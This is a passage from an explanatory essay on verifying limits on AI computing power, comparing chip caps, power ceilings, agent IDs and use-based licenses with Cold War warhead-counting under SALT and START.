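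Even a purely domestic limit can need an inventory of chips. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company could use at most 5 percent of its chips to make models more capable, so a company with a million chips could use 50,000. If it hid 100,000 from the auditors, it could use 145,000: the hidden chips plus 5 percent of the declared 900,000. The group thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how a company divides its chips, if penalties were harsh enough. A government can threaten a company with such penalties much more easily than it can threaten a rival state.

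Two other kinds of rule don't require counting chips, but neither limits how much AI another state uses. A state can limit how many foreign AI agents use its own websites, because it controls those websites. A state that promises to provide something, such as access to a particular model, can prove that it did so without revealing what its other chips are doing.

### The limits side by side

| Limit | What it bounds | Who must cooperate | What a rival can see from outside | Chip inventory needed to check a state? | How it loosens |
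|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip holdings cap | Total computing power | The state, chip makers and data-center owners | Large sites | Yes, but no usage records | Agents per unit of computing power rose about 77 percent in a year |
| Customer quotas | Each customer's use | All providers, and a body that adds up their records | Nothing | Yes, to catch self-hosting | As fast as customers multiply |
| Cap on providers' sales | Tokens sold | All providers | Nothing | Yes, to catch self-hosting and private use | Each token is worth more as models improve |
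| Agent IDs | Agents that need an ID, if IDs are scarce | Issuers and websites | IDs shown to foreign websites | Yes, for a limit on all agents | As more agents share each ID |
| Cap on concurrent agents | Agents running, but not how much they do | Everyone who runs a server | At most, how many a site could run | Yes | As agents get faster and use larger models |
| Use-based licenses | Who may use a model and why | Providers and a licensing body | Almost nothing | Yes | As open models catch up, recently in about three months |
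| Power cap | Megawatts | Power companies and site owners | Large sites and large violations | At least a list of sites | About 30 percent more computing power a year |

The rates in the last column measure different things, so they don't show which limit loosens fastest. A government would also have to choose what to hold constant. A cap of a million H100-equivalents always allows the same computing power, but a government that wants to hold the number of agents constant would have to lower the cap by more than 40 percent after a year like the last one.

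### How the superpowers counted warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. They cared about warheads, but satellite photos couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried. The 1972 SALT agreement therefore froze the number of missile launchers, such as silos, which satellites could photograph.

Missiles that carried several warheads made this a poor measure. Under SALT II, signed in 1979, once a country had tested a missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The START treaty of 1991 assigned each missile type a number of warheads. Each Soviet SS-18 counted as ten, for example, and inspectors could look under the nose cones of some missiles to check that they carried no more than their assigned number.

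The numbers were partly a political choice. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry more than a dozen bombs. Both sides accepted this because bombers are slow, which makes them less useful for a surprise attack.

An AI treaty could assign a number of agents to each type of chip in the same way. If a treaty used the Artificial Analysis benchmark figures of 57.5 agents for a GB300 and 1.4 for an H200, a state allowed ten million agents could own about 174,000 GB300s or 7.1 million H200s. Inspectors would not have to count agents, but the treaty would then be a chip cap that weighted each type of chip differently.

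The comparison with missiles fails partly because better software can greatly increase how many agents a chip runs, whereas a software update doesn't let a missile tested with ten warheads carry forty. Negotiators would have to revise the figures for agents per chip often, and each revision would help whichever side owned more of the chips that the revision favored. Chips also have civilian uses, unlike missiles, and the same chip can switch from serving hospital patients to serving hackers within a day.

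The biggest difference from START is the number of items to track. START allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers, most of them in silos, on submarines or at known bases. The world has more than 20 million AI chips, and a person can carry one. START's monitoring of production probably transfers best. American inspectors watched the gates of the missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock to see what came out. Chip production is concentrated too, since it depends on TSMC, ASML and just three makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

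### Combining an inventory with limits on power and use

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty already combines a chip count with monitoring of what the chips do. Two states that wanted to limit use without capping holdings could build on it like this:

1. Each state declares its AI chips, and investigators search for any it left out.
2. Chip makers report every new chip, and inspectors check that it arrives at a declared site. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that if this works, the search for hidden chips has to happen only once, when the agreement starts.
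3. Each site gets a power ceiling based on its chips. At 1,600 watts each, 50,000 H100-equivalents would get 80 megawatts.
4. Operators log their tokens and chip-hours, and inspectors recheck a random sample.
5. Owners switch off chips they don't need, and inspectors seal them.

Each part would catch a different kind of cheating. If an operator smuggled 20,000 extra H100-equivalents into the 80-megawatt site and ran them all, its power use would rise to about 112 megawatts. A meter would detect the increase, though a satellite estimate might miss it. If the operator instead ran secret work on its declared chips, the power ceiling wouldn't detect it, and inspectors would have to find the gap in the operator's logs. If the state built a secret data center, only the chip inventory or an informant would be likely to reveal it.

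Inspectors would often find something odd that had an innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking questions, then investigating one site closely, then demanding more intrusive checks, and finally demanding that the state switch off some of its chips until the matter is settled. The SALT talks created a permanent commission where American and Soviet officials could discuss such problems in private, and an AI agreement could create a similar one.

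At first, the parties would probably have to manage without meters inside the chips. The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia designed them to find software faults, and an owner could tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

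The main objection to this combination is that it is at least as intrusive as a chip cap. Both require a state to reveal where its chips are and let foreigners look for undeclared ones, but the combination also requires records of what the chips do, which are more sensitive than an inventory. Baker and colleagues note that declarations of use would contain a company's most valuable secrets, such as its model weights, so inspectors would need ways to check the declarations without reading them. A list of data centers could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

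So a government that rejects a chip cap because it doesn't want inspectors has even more reason to reject the combination, but one that objects to a permanent ceiling might prefer the combination. Under it, China could keep buying and making chips until it caught up with the United States, and American companies could keep selling them. Hospitals could get more computing power if the agreement limited only certain uses.

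That freedom has a drawback if the agreement collapses. A state with five million sealed chips in working data centers could start using them within days, while a state that had kept to a chip cap would need months or years to buy more chips and build data centers for them.
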